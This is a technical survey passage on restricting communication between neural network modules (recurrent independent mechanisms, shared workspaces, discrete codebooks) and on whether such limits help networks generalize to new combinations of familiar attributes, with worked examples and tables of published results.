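# Discrete and capacity-limited communication between neural modules, and generalization to new combinations

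## Modules, messages and new combinations

Many neural networks consist of parts that pass vectors of numbers to one another at every step of a computation. Each part may track one moving object in a video or handle one word of a sentence. In the standard designs, any part can send any vector to any other part. Around 2019, a group of researchers, many of them at the Mila institute in Montreal, began to argue for restricting this communication. In their networks, only a few parts communicate at a time, or all parts share one small memory, or every message must come from a learned list. The question is whether such restrictions help a network handle unseen combinations of familiar things.

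For example, a system might receive a picture of one coloured shape and report its colour and shape. Four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and three shapes (circle, rectangle, triangle) make twelve possible pairs, and training covers ten of them. The red circle and the yellow triangle appear only in the test, though the training pictures include many other red shapes and many circles of other colours.

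Abramov (2026), in *Complexity Induction*, ran this experiment with a small convolutional network, a standard design for images. The network had a separate output label for each pair, so "red-circle" was no more related to "red-triangle" than to any other label. In every run, it scored above 99% on the ten pairs used in training and 0% on the two held-out pairs. The output layer partly explains the 0%, because no training picture was labeled "red-circle" and so training only pushed that output down.

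Abramov then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer with soft labels, which give a picture of a red triangle a little credit for every label containing "red" or "triangle". Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to 77% on average. The soft labels hint that names share parts, so the network had some help. But the frozen layers, trained without red circles, already separated colour and shape well enough for a linear layer to use. Results depended heavily on which pairs were missing. With the green circle and the blue triangle held out, average accuracy was 41%, and accuracy on the blue triangle was only 10%.

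We can divide the system into one module that reads the colour, one that reads the shape and one that gives the answer. A *module* is a part of a network that has its own state or its own parameters (learned weights) and receives messages from other parts. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the papers discussed here count each input position as a module. All positions in a layer use the same weights but have different states. In other networks, each module has its own weights, so a result about transformer positions may not apply to them.

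A *message* is the vector or symbol that one module passes to another, or that a module receives after the network has blended several. A *communication bottleneck* is any limit on which modules may send messages, how much the network may store, or which values a message may take. The *capacity* of a message is the number of bits it can carry. For a discrete message, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages. Identifying one of four colours takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and identifying one of three shapes takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A vector of 64 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has room for 2,048 bits, far more than the task needs.

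A single symbol for the whole pair needs log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits, the same as the colour and shape messages combined. Capacity alone therefore does not distinguish a code with reusable parts from one that gives every pair its own symbol. Only the code with reusable parts offers an obvious way to send a red circle for the first time.

### Three kinds of limit

One way to narrow the channel is to limit which modules communicate. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) uses a set of recurrent modules, which carry a state from one time step to the next. At each step, only the few modules that best match the current input update their states and read from the others. The messages are still arbitrary vectors.

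Designers can also limit how much the modules share. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced direct messages between pairs of modules with a small memory. Modules compete to write to it, and all of them read from it.

The designer can instead keep the connections between modules unchanged and limit which values the messages can take. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) cut each message vector into G segments and replaced each segment with the nearest of L vectors in a learned codebook. This allows L^G possible messages, or G·log₂ L bits. With their illustrative values of L = 30 and G = 15, the capacity is about 74 bits, far less than that of an unrestricted vector but far more than the 3.58 bits of the colour-shape task.

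These limits are independent. A network can let only one module send messages without restricting their content, or let every module send messages but limit them to a few symbols. Liu and colleagues consider their codebook and the shared workspace complementary and suggest using them together.

These networks draw on older ideas about minds and language. In the 1980s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor each described minds as collections of narrow specialists, and Minsky called his version a society. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, adds a shared workspace to which specialists have limited write access and whose contents reach all of them. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, describe the theory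 as an account of attention, working memory and information sharing between brain modules. The codebook is modelled on human language. Liu and colleagues point out that two people may have quite different ideas of what a cat is, yet the shared word lets them communicate. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn also posed a challenge in 1988, recounted in Li's *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022). They argued that neural networks lack systematicity, the property by which the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand related ones. These ideas are reasons to try a bottleneck, but they are not evidence that one works in a trained network.

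### How attention builds a message

All of these architectures can use the same operation to move information between modules, key-query-value attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the form now in general use. The receiving module produces a *query*, a vector that encodes what it is looking for. Every sending module produces a *key*, which encodes what it has on offer, and a *value*, which is the content. Learned linear maps compute all three from the modules' states. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the messages are

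$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of receiver and sender. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that receiver, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The message is the average of the values under those weights.

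Suppose the answer module needs the colour. Its query and the colour module's key are both (2, 0, 0, 0), and the shape module's key is (0, 2, 0, 0).

1. The query's dot product with the colour key is 4, and with the shape key 0.
2. Here d_k = 4, so both scores are divided by √4 = 2, which gives 2 and 0.
3. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 for colour and 1/8.39 ≈ 0.12 for shape.
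4. If the colour module's value is (10, 0) and the shape module's is (0, 10), the answer module receives (8.8, 1.2).

The division by √d_k keeps training stable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries a typical score has a magnitude of around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which stalls learning. They also ran eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own linear maps, and joined the results. Using several heads lets a module collect several kinds of information in one step.

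Two features of attention matter for new combinations. First, the receiver selects its source by content rather than by fixed wiring, so the same module can take input from any sender with a fitting key. Goyal and colleagues compare this to a function in a programming language that accepts any argument of the right type. Second, the softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. In the example, 12% of the message meant to carry colour is about shape. If the answer module has only received red mixed with a trace of triangle or rectangle during training, a red circle will give it a vector it has never received before. Keeping only the highest-scoring sender would give (10, 0), and rounding the message to the nearest entry in a codebook might do the same.

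### What counts as a new combination

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, train on a subset S_train of the grid C₁ × C₂, where C₁ is the set of colours and C₂ is the set of shapes, and test on all the remaining pairs. Generalization to new combinations, also called systematic or compositional generalization, is correct behaviour on those remaining pairs, under some conditions.

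In a test of generalization to new combinations, no test pair of colour and shape may occur in training, but every colour and every shape in the test must occur somewhere in training. Otherwise, a purple circle could be included when the training data contained nothing purple, and it would test an unseen colour. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, choose their training pairs to meet the second condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) extends that condition to rules. "Jump twice and turn left" can serve as a new test command only if training has covered both the words and the ways of joining them. The relation between inputs and correct answers must also be the same in training and testing.

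With more than two attributes, tests that fit the definition can be easy or hard. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) grades them by a number c, the smallest number of attribute values that a test item may share with its nearest training item. Suppose the attributes are size, shape and colour, and the test item is a small blue cube. At c = 2 the training data may include small red cubes, so a network that has stored "small cube" as a single unit can still pass. At c = 1 the test includes items in which no two values occurred together in training, and a network that relies on such units fails. At c = 0 the values themselves may be new. Across more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets, no model succeeded at c = 0, almost every model was perfect on combinations from training, and in between, accuracy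 mostly rose with c. A score for "compositional generalization" is therefore of little use without knowing how far the test items were from the training items.

*CLEVR* (2016), a dataset of questions about pictures of simple solids, includes a test of new combinations that also checks whether the individual values are familiar. In training, cubes come in four colours, cylinders in the other four, and spheres in all eight. At test, cubes and cylinders swap colours. The models answered questions about the colour of spheres about as well as before, so they had learned the colours, but one model's accuracy on cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%.

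### Other differences between training and test

New combinations are one kind of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between training and test data. Papers on modular networks often use other kinds. Goyal and colleagues trained their 2019 model on four bouncing balls and tested it on six to eight. They also tried longer sequences and larger images. In *COGITAO* (2025), Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues trained networks to move, rotate or otherwise transform objects on a grid, and varied the scene separately from the combination of transformations. The table compares these shifts with the running example.

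| What differs at test | In the colour-shape example | A published test |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of familiar values | A red circle, after red triangles and blue circles | Sethi and colleagues: 100% on held-out colour-shape pairs, with 75% of pairs in training |
| Number of objects | Four shapes in a picture instead of one | Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues: 90.1% on 3–4 objects after training on 1–2 |
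| Length of the sequence | A longer pause between picture and answer | Goyal and colleagues, 2019: perfect copying across a gap of 200 steps after training on 50 |
| Image resolution | The same shapes on a finer pixel grid | Goyal and colleagues, 2019: 38.1% on digits at 24×24 pixels after training at 14×14 |
| Range of input values | A circle larger than any in training | Sethi and colleagues: 51.5% on radii outside the training range of 5–20 pixels |

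Success on one row does not imply success on another, because each row tests a different ability. A network that applies the same weights to every object should have little trouble with a fifth object. To handle a circle of unfamiliar size, a network must have learned a function that stays correct outside the range of its training data. For a new combination such as a red circle, whatever the network stores about red must not depend on the shapes that red appeared with in training. A network can meet either of the first two requirements without meeting this one.

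Sethi and colleagues trained one image generator on size, position, shape and colour together. On unseen combinations of familiar values, it got all four attributes right every time. Size accuracy fell to 54.6% for sizes outside the training range, and position accuracy fell to zero for positions outside the range. The out-of-range positions also reduced shape accuracy to 32%, although the shapes were familiar.

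Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues found the reverse. A transformer adapted to grids reached 90.1% with more objects and 77.0% on larger grids, but the same architecture, trained on several transformations and tested on unseen pairs of them, scored 0%. It also scored only 60% to 69% on fresh examples of its training pairs, so poor learning could explain the failure. That explanation is less plausible for a recurrent transformer in the same study, which reached about 80% on the familiar pairs but 0.1% on the new ones.

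Liu and colleagues set out to test whether shared discrete symbols promote systematic generalization. Their out-of-distribution tests use fewer objects, balls of different sizes, gaps of a different length, new image resolutions and different starting frames in Atari games. An improvement on any of these tests shows greater robustness to that shift. Unlike the red circle test, none of them withholds a particular pairing of familiar values from training.

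## Why a narrow channel might make components reusable

Several papers contribute to the case for communication bottlenecks. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, supplied the starting idea. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, developed it at length, and the papers that introduced the architectures between 2019 and 2022 added hypotheses of their own. Together they give an argument with four premises:

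1. The world consists of mechanisms that interact sparsely.
2. A narrow channel forces each module to do its own part of the work and send only the result.
3. When all modules share one vocabulary, one module can take another's place as sender or receiver.
4. A receiver that has learned what each symbol means can handle symbols in arrangements that never occurred in training.

If all four premises hold, a network trained on red triangles and blue circles should also handle a red circle, but each premise can fail independently of the others.

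### Mechanisms that rarely interact

Goyal and colleagues illustrated the first premise in 2019 with two balls. Each moves under the Earth's gravity, but the pull between them is weak, so they affect each other strongly only when they collide. A model could give each ball its own module and let the modules communicate only around collisions. "Independence" here refers to the rules of motion, not to the balls' positions, which may well be correlated. Learning how one mechanism works reveals nothing about another, and changing one does not change the others.

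Goyal and Bengio express the same idea with a factor graph, which splits a joint probability into factors that each involve some of the variables:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;\prod_j f_j(x_{S_j})$$

S_j is the set of variables in factor j. Any distribution fits this form, since a single factor could cover every variable. The premise is that the sets S_j are small. As evidence, Goyal and Bengio point to language. For example, the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves very few variables but still makes a strong prediction.

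In 2017, Bengio proposed a design based on this observation but reported no experiments. A large vector holds everything the network currently represents, and attention picks a few elements of it to form a much smaller vector. A separate network then checks whether the small vector agrees with what happens later. Training should favour representations in which a few elements are enough to make a useful statement.

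In many domains, interactions are not sparse. In a cluster of twenty stars, every star pulls on every other star all the time, which makes 190 constant pairwise interactions. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that the pixels of an image are not sparse either, since it is very hard to predict one pixel from three others. They therefore claim sparsity only for high-level variables, the kind that people can name in words, and leave tasks such as turning pixels into objects to other mechanisms. They also suggest keeping direct links between neighbouring modules alongside the narrow global channel.

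This defence makes the premise more plausible, but it requires the network to find the right high-level variables. Bengio hoped the bottleneck itself would push training towards them. If it does not, a narrow channel between modules that represent the wrong things will discard information the task needs.

### Dividing the work

Ordinary networks have trouble keeping independent processes separate. In a recurrent network, every unit can connect to every other unit. Goyal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that to keep k independent processes of equal size separate, training would have to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of these connections to exactly zero. That is half of the connections for two processes and 90% for ten. A modular architecture leaves out most of these connections from the start.

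A narrow channel is also supposed to give each module a distinct job. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) argues that if only a few modules may communicate at each step, the network cannot apply all its skills at once and has to work in steps that each use a specialized skill. The paper repeats three hypotheses from earlier papers about why this should improve generalization: the design matches data that come from sparse interactions, specialized modules should be more robust in new combinations, and each module should need fewer training examples.

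In the colour-shape task, a module with a four-bit channel cannot send the whole picture, so it may send just the colour instead. But this works only if the module that gives the answer does not receive the picture itself. Otherwise, that module may ignore the messages and memorize an answer for each picture. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) tested this concern with four modules that share one small pretrained language model. The task was to apply a chain of operations, described in words, to numbers modulo 17. When each module received the whole chain, nine of ten trained networks fitted all the two-step training problems exactly but got only 5% to 11% of held-out chains right, compared with about 6% for guessing. Limiting the messages may therefore achieve little unless each module's input is also limited.

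Modules may also divide the work in the wrong place. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, gave small networks a task with an obvious division, in which a separate random function mapped each of four inputs to its own output. Four separate paths would solve the task, but the networks mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later. Far more solutions mix the inputs than keep them separate. Adding noise of constant size to the units did not help, because such noise acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which mixing does not increase. Noise that grew with a unit's activity did produce four separate paths, although the number of training examples this took rose exponentially with the number of functions. In this experiment, a penalty on mixing separated the paths without any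 communication bottleneck.

Networks built from modules from the start have a similar problem. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) found that training the whole network on its task did not lead modules to adopt the division of labour present in the data, even though that division would have improved performance. In November 2026, *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* still treated the choice of which modules should communicate as an open question. It cites evidence that adding connections between sub-networks can weaken specialization, which fits this section's premise.

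Goyal and Bengio accept that there may be a huge number of ways to divide knowledge into modules, and they propose choosing among them by looking at causes. For example, a model of altitude A and average temperature B can store either P(A) and P(B | A) or P(B) and P(A | B), and both versions can fit the data equally well. If the data then come from a more mountainous country, P(A) changes but P(B | A) stays the same, so the first model has to update only one part, while the second has to update both. In experiments that Goyal and Bengio recount, models with the correct causal direction adapted faster, and the difference was clearest with only about 10 to 30 new examples. Here the information about where to divide the knowledge comes from a change in the data, so a network trained on one fixed distribution doesn't get it, however narrow its channel.

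A channel can also be too narrow. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 pairs. A 6-bit message can take only 64 values, so some pairs must share a message, and the receiver can identify at most 64 of the 100 correctly. Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that the best bottleneck is the tightest one that still allows the lowest training error. The right width varies from input to input because some pictures contain more objects than others, so their network chooses among several codebooks for each message. A designer can also widen the channel until the training error stops falling, but that weakens the pressure to divide the work, which was the reason for the limit.

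### One vocabulary for all modules

Suppose one module detects fire by smell and another detects it by sight. A third module should react the same way to either warning. Goyal and Bengio use this example to argue that modules need a common code, and that a channel that broadcasts to every module encourages one. If each sender-receiver pair had its own code, ten modules could end up with 90 codes, and a receiver that had learned only the smell module's code couldn't use a warning from the sight module.

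In their 2021 paper on the codebook, Liu and colleagues expected a shared set of symbols to make the common language easier to learn, because modules have fewer meanings to coordinate. They also expected that it should be easier to "hot-swap" one component for another, because familiar symbols recur in new situations.

A common codebook fixes which vectors the modules may send, but not what each vector means. The colour module could use symbol 7 for green while the shape module uses it for a star. Goyal and Bengio note a related problem with attention, where the receiver cannot easily tell from a value which module sent it. They suggest sending a key or name with each value, so that the receiver gets "colour: 7" instead of just "7". A fixed order, with the colour symbol always first, would also work.

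Marincat's tenth network shows that a network can depend on its messages without having a common vocabulary. Each of its modules could see the whole chain of operations, but the network still needed its communication channel to reach 84% on chains of three operations. Marincat then took messages from one problem and inserted them into another where they should have stood for the same number, but the transplants failed. A message's meaning depended on the problem it came from, so the messages were not reusable symbols.

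Training is usually expected to give messages the same meaning across modules. In their 2021 paper on the shared workspace, Goyal and colleagues train all modules together and expect a common language to result. Their example is a car in which an alarm may come from a sound module or a vision module and must override the current behaviour in either case. This reasoning holds if both modules raise alarms during training, but if every alarm came from the vision module, nothing would train the sound module to use the same symbol. The argument also depends on modules specializing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their motivation applies less well when components do not specialize, since modules that all do a little of everything have no distinct part to exchange.

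### One hundred combinations

The last premise is that a receiver can understand a new arrangement of symbols once it has learned each symbol. Whether this helps depends on what the symbols stand for. Suppose a module must report one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. It could use a *holistic code*, which gives every pair its own symbol, or a *factored code*, which uses one symbol for the colour and one for the shape.

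| | Holistic code | Factored code |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in a message | 1 | 2 |
| Values a symbol can take | 100 | 10 |
| Possible messages | 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Capacity | log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits | 2 · log₂ 10 ≈ 6.64 bits |
| Symbol meanings to learn | 100 | 20 |
| Meanings that occur in 60 training pairs | 60 | all 20, if the pairs are well chosen |

Suppose training covers 60 of the 100 pairs, and every colour and every shape occurs with several partners. In the holistic code, 40 symbols never occur in training, so the receiver cannot learn what they mean and the sender cannot learn when to produce them. In the factored code, the message for an unseen red circle consists of the colour symbol learned from red triangles and the shape symbol learned from blue circles.

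Including each value once in the training data is not enough. Ten training pairs could cover all 20 values if each colour came with its own shape, such as red with a circle. But the receiver could then infer the shape from the colour symbol and never learn the shape symbols.

Both codes need the same capacity, as with the twelve pairs earlier, so a capacity limit alone cannot favour the factored code. This matters for research on emergent communication, in which artificial agents develop a code to solve a task together. According to *CtD* (2026), a key assumption of that field is that a discrete channel with restricted capacity encourages compositional codes.

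Dividing the message into two symbols also does not guarantee that each symbol has a reusable meaning. Suppose the colours and the shapes are each numbered from 0 to 9, with red as 3, circle as 4 and triangle as 5. A sender could use the sum of the two numbers, modulo 10, as its first symbol and the shape's number as its second. A red circle becomes (7, 4) and a red triangle becomes (8, 5). Each pair still has its own message, and the capacity is still 6.64 bits, but no symbol stands for red. A receiver could recover the colour if it had learned to subtract the second symbol from the first, modulo 10, but not if it had learned a fixed meaning for each symbol.

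Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023) state the requirement formally in *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*. Combinations and messages must match one to one, each position in the message must always represent the same attribute, and each symbol in that position must always represent the same value. They call every other one-to-one code holistic, including the code with sums. With m attributes of v values each, there are (v^m)! one-to-one codes, of which m!(v!)^m are factored. For ten colours and ten shapes, 2 · (10!)² ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ of the 100! ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ one-to-one codes are factored, so one chosen at random would practically never be factored.

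If each object has one of two colours and one of two shapes, and each message is two letters, each either a or b, there are 256 ways to assign messages to objects. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) sorts them into 8 compositional codes, 16 holistic codes and 232 codes in which some objects share a message. A task that requires the receiver to tell all four objects apart rules out the 232, but it doesn't favour the compositional codes over the holistic ones.

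Something else must favour the factored code, and the main candidate is simplicity. A complete dictionary has 20 entries for the factored code and 100 for the holistic code. Ren and colleagues compare codes by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given mapping, and show that factored codes need much shorter programs than typical holistic ones. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), factored codes are also generally faster to learn. Ren and colleagues stress that a compact mapping is different from a message that carries little information. A bottleneck limits the information in each message, but reusable symbols require a compact mapping.

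Some researchers therefore use iterated learning, instead of a narrow channel, to apply the pressure. A new network learns to imitate the code of an earlier one, and the process repeats over several generations, which should favour codes that are easy to learn. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, with far more possible messages than combinations so that the size of the message space would not affect the result. They also describe how too much compression leads to ambiguous codes, and how a demand for distinct messages alone leads to holistic ones.

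Even a perfectly factored code may not be enough for generalization to new combinations, because the receiver can still treat each pair of symbols as a unit. If it has learned one response for "red, triangle" and another for "blue, circle", the message "red, circle" is new to it although both symbols are familiar. According to earlier work that Qian and colleagues cite, networks that receive the separate factors of a task as input usually do not learn to combine them. The receiver therefore also needs reusable parts. Goyal and Bengio propose general rules with variables, such as "if X is human and X is hungry, X looks for food", instead of separate rules about particular people such as John. A receiver of this kind would apply one rule for naming colours to any symbol in the colour position. Its success with a red circle would depend as much on its own structure as on the limit on messages.

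### What discreteness adds

Discreteness and low capacity are separate properties of a channel. A discrete message with 32 segments, each chosen from a codebook of 1,024 vectors, can carry 10 bits per segment, or 320 bits in total. A single continuous number sent over a noisy line can carry only a few bits if there is enough noise. If discrete messages have an advantage of their own, it must come from something other than low capacity.

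The benefit most likely comes from rounding each message to the nearest codebook vector. In the earlier attention example, a trace of the shape turned the message for red from (10, 0) into (8.8, 1.2). Suppose the codebook contains (10, 0) for red and (0, 10) for yellow. The distorted message is 1.7 units from red and 12.4 from yellow, so it is rounded to exactly (10, 0), which removes the trace of the shape. The answer module then receives the same vector for a red circle as it did for red triangles in training. Rounding corrects any disturbance smaller than half the distance to the nearest other codebook vector, which is about 7.1 units here. Liu and colleagues describe this as insensitivity to variation within a category. They also proved error bounds for discrete messages, but only for new samples from the training distribution.

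The same rounding does harm when the input contains a new value. Suppose training contained no orange, and an orange circle produces the colour message (5.5, 4.5). That is 6.4 units from red and 7.8 from yellow, so the receiver gets (10, 0), the vector for red. A continuous message would have preserved the colour's difference from both red and yellow, which a receiver might have used. Rounding also magnifies small differences near the boundary. The messages (5.1, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.1) are 0.3 units apart before rounding and 14.1 units apart afterwards. We should therefore expect discrete messages to help with new combinations of familiar values, but to help little or do harm when the values themselves are new.

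Proponents of narrow channels recognized this drawback. Bengio wrote in 2017 that putting a thought into a sentence loses information, and he did not want to return to purely symbolic representations. Liu and colleagues let their 2022 network choose among several codebooks and found that adding a continuous option improved performance on some tasks.

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) compares discrete and continuous messages directly. Four agents communicated about collisions between objects, with 20 training runs for each kind of message. Accuracy on held-out data was comparable, but the discrete messages divided more clearly into parts. None of the discrete runs collapsed during training, while 5 of the 20 continuous runs did. Both kinds of message had 40 dimensions, but the discrete messages consisted of eight symbols with five possible values each,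 which carry at most 18.6 bits, and 40 continuous numbers can carry many times more. The clearer structure and greater stability could therefore come from discreteness, low capacity or both.

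## Limiting which modules update and communicate: recurrent independent mechanisms

An ordinary recurrent network stores its state in one vector, and every input can change all of it. Recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), introduced by Goyal and colleagues in 2019, divide this vector among modules, for example six with 100 numbers each. Each module has its own weights and is usually an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit whose learned gates control what it keeps and overwrites. At every time step the modules compete for the input, and only the winners update their states and read from the other modules.

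### One time step

Let h_{t,k} be the state of module k at time t. The input is a matrix with one row for each element, such as one region of an image. The network adds a row of zeros, the *null element*, and we can call the result X. Each module forms a query from its own state and attends to the rows of X:

$$A_k=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{t,k}W^q_k\,(XW^e)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_e}}\right)XW^v$$

Each module has its own query matrix W^q_k, and all modules share the matrices W^e and W^v, which produce the keys and values. The k_A modules that put the least weight on the null element win, and they form the set S_t. Only they run their recurrent update:

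$$\tilde h_{t,k}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{LSTM}_k(h_{t,k},A_k) & k\in S_t\\ h_{t,k} & k\notin S_t\end{cases}$$

Each winner then forms a second query q̃_k and uses it to read from all modules, including the losers and itself. The rows of K̃ and Ṽ are the modules' keys and values:

$$h_{t+1,k}=\tilde h_{t,k}+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_k\tilde K^{T}}{\sqrt{d_e}}\right)\tilde V,\qquad k\in S_t$$

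Suppose six modules, four of which may be active, read a single pixel. The null element is all zeros and its key is a linear function of it, so the key is zero and the null element's score is always 0. A module whose score for the pixel is s therefore gives the pixel a weight of eˢ/(eˢ + 1).

1. The six modules have scores of 2, 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −2, so their weights on the pixel are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12.
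2. Modules 1 to 4 win. The null element's value is also zero, so module 1 receives 0.88 times the pixel's value vector and module 4 receives 0.50 times the same vector.
3. Modules 1 to 4 run their LSTM updates. Modules 5 and 6 keep their states exactly.
4. Modules 1 to 4 each compare their query with six keys and add the weighted average of six values to their state. Modules 5 and 6 supply keys and values but read nothing.

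In the second step, all the winning modules receive the same vector at different strengths, which does little to make them focus on different aspects of the input. *RigLSTM* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is meant to address this weakness. The fourth step lets winning modules read from losing ones because, as Goyal and colleagues argue, a module unrelated to the current input may still hold useful context.

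### A limit on updates, not on bits

Six modules could exchange 30 messages per step, one for each ordered pair of different modules, and 20 of these still pass in the example. Nothing limits their content either. Goyal and colleagues generally used value vectors of 32 numbers. At 32 bits per number, each vector can hold 1,024 bits, compared with about 74 bits in the earlier codebook example. As an option, they mention also restricting each winner to its few best-matching senders. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) accordingly describes the modules' states as not entirely independent.

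The bottleneck therefore limits which modules update. It protects stored information, since a losing module carries its state forward unchanged. This could help modules divide the work, but it does little to make messages reusable, because each module has its own matrices for producing values and nothing ensures that two modules encode the same fact in the same way.

The output side has no bottleneck, because the network joins the states of all six modules into one vector and passes it to a single decoder. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this decoder can fail in a new environment even if the modules still work there. A decoder that has learned to respond to whole combinations of module states would have this problem with a red circle.

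Limiting which modules update also does not save computation in practice. The 2019 implementation computed every module's update, then discarded the updates for modules that were not selected. When Wang and colleagues timed the design on digit images, it took about ten times as long as an LSTM with the same state size.

### What changed between training and test

| Test | Training | Test | Kind of shift |
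|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A gap of 50 steps | A gap of 200 steps | Length |
| Sequential MNIST | Digits at 14×14 pixels | 16×16, 19×19 and 24×24 pixels | Resolution, and with it length |
| Bouncing balls | Four balls | Six to eight balls, or a hidden region | Number of objects, or occlusion |
| Object picking | Familiar distractors | Unseen distractors | Unfamiliar objects |
| Simulated runner | Undisturbed joints | Noise in the joints | Noise |
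| Atari games | One game | The same game | None imposed |

Unlike the red-circle test, none of these tests withholds a pairing of familiar values. The bouncing-ball test is the closest, because a scene with seven balls contains familiar parts in an unfamiliar number. The object-picking test might also be close, because its objects have a type and one of six colours, so an unseen distractor could be a new pairing of a familiar type and colour. But Goyal and colleagues describe the distractors only as new, and the agent has to ignore them, not identify them.

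### Copying across a longer gap

In the copying task, the network receives ten random digits, then a run of blanks, then a marker that signals when to reproduce the digits. Every architecture learned this with 50 blanks. With 200 blanks, RIMs still had a cross-entropy of 0.00. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct digit. A transformer scored 0.54, and the relational memory core, a recurrent network whose memory slots exchange information by attention at every step, scored 0.13. An LSTM with 600 units scored 3.56, and one with 300 units scored 4.32. With natural logarithms, guessing evenly among the nine possible digits would score ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the LSTMs did worse than guessing because they gave high probability to wrong digits.

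One simple explanation is that a module not selected during the blanks keeps its digits unchanged, however long the gap is, while an LSTM updates all its units 200 times. Goyal and colleagues did observe a distinct pattern of active modules during the blanks. However, the number of active modules is fixed, so with four of six active, only two can be inactive at any step, even when the input is blank.

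The ablations, in which Goyal and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time, complicate this explanation:

| Network | Error, gap of 50 | Error, gap of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine modules, four active | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Nine modules, two active | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Nine modules, all active | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Six modules, all active, no input attention | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| One module, no input attention | 0.0 | 0.2 |
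| Six modules, five active, no communication | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Six modules, four active, no communication | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 0.00 | 3.56 |

With all nine modules active, the modules don't compete, yet the error at 200 steps is about one fifteenth of the LSTM's. A single module, which has no others to compete or communicate with, does about as well as the nine. Goyal and colleagues note that a single module is not quite an LSTM, because it can read from itself through attention. Something in this attention step may therefore account for most of the advantage over the LSTM, and sparse activation for the rest.

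The networks without communication failed even at the gap they had trained on, so separate modules need to exchange information to do the task. These results provide little evidence about whether limiting that exchange helps a network generalize.

### Digits at a higher resolution

Sequential MNIST presents a handwritten digit one black or white pixel at a time, row by row, and the network classifies the digit at the end. A 14×14 image takes 196 steps and a 24×24 image takes 576. Goyal and colleagues expected some modules to process the strokes and stay inactive over the empty regions, which grow with the resolution. The table gives the percentage of digits each network classified correctly after training at 14×14, averaged over three runs.

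| Network | 16×16 | 19×19 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, four of six active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, five of six active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIMs, all six active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Relational memory core | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

RIMs lead clearly at the two higher resolutions with four active modules, but with five they lose that lead and do worse than with all six. If sparsity alone produced the gain, the results with five active modules should fall between those with four and six. Goyal and colleagues conclude from the copying task that activating 30% to 70% of the modules works best. Five of six is outside that range, but this doesn't explain why six would beat five. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were three runs and no published spread.

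Two later papers help to separate the causes. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mittal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with the original paper, reports 88.9%, 67.1% and 38.1% for RIMs. Its own network, BRIMs, adds a second layer of modules that also feeds back to the first, and reached 51.4% at 24×24. Two layers without the feedback reached 50.3%, so most of that gain came from the second layer.

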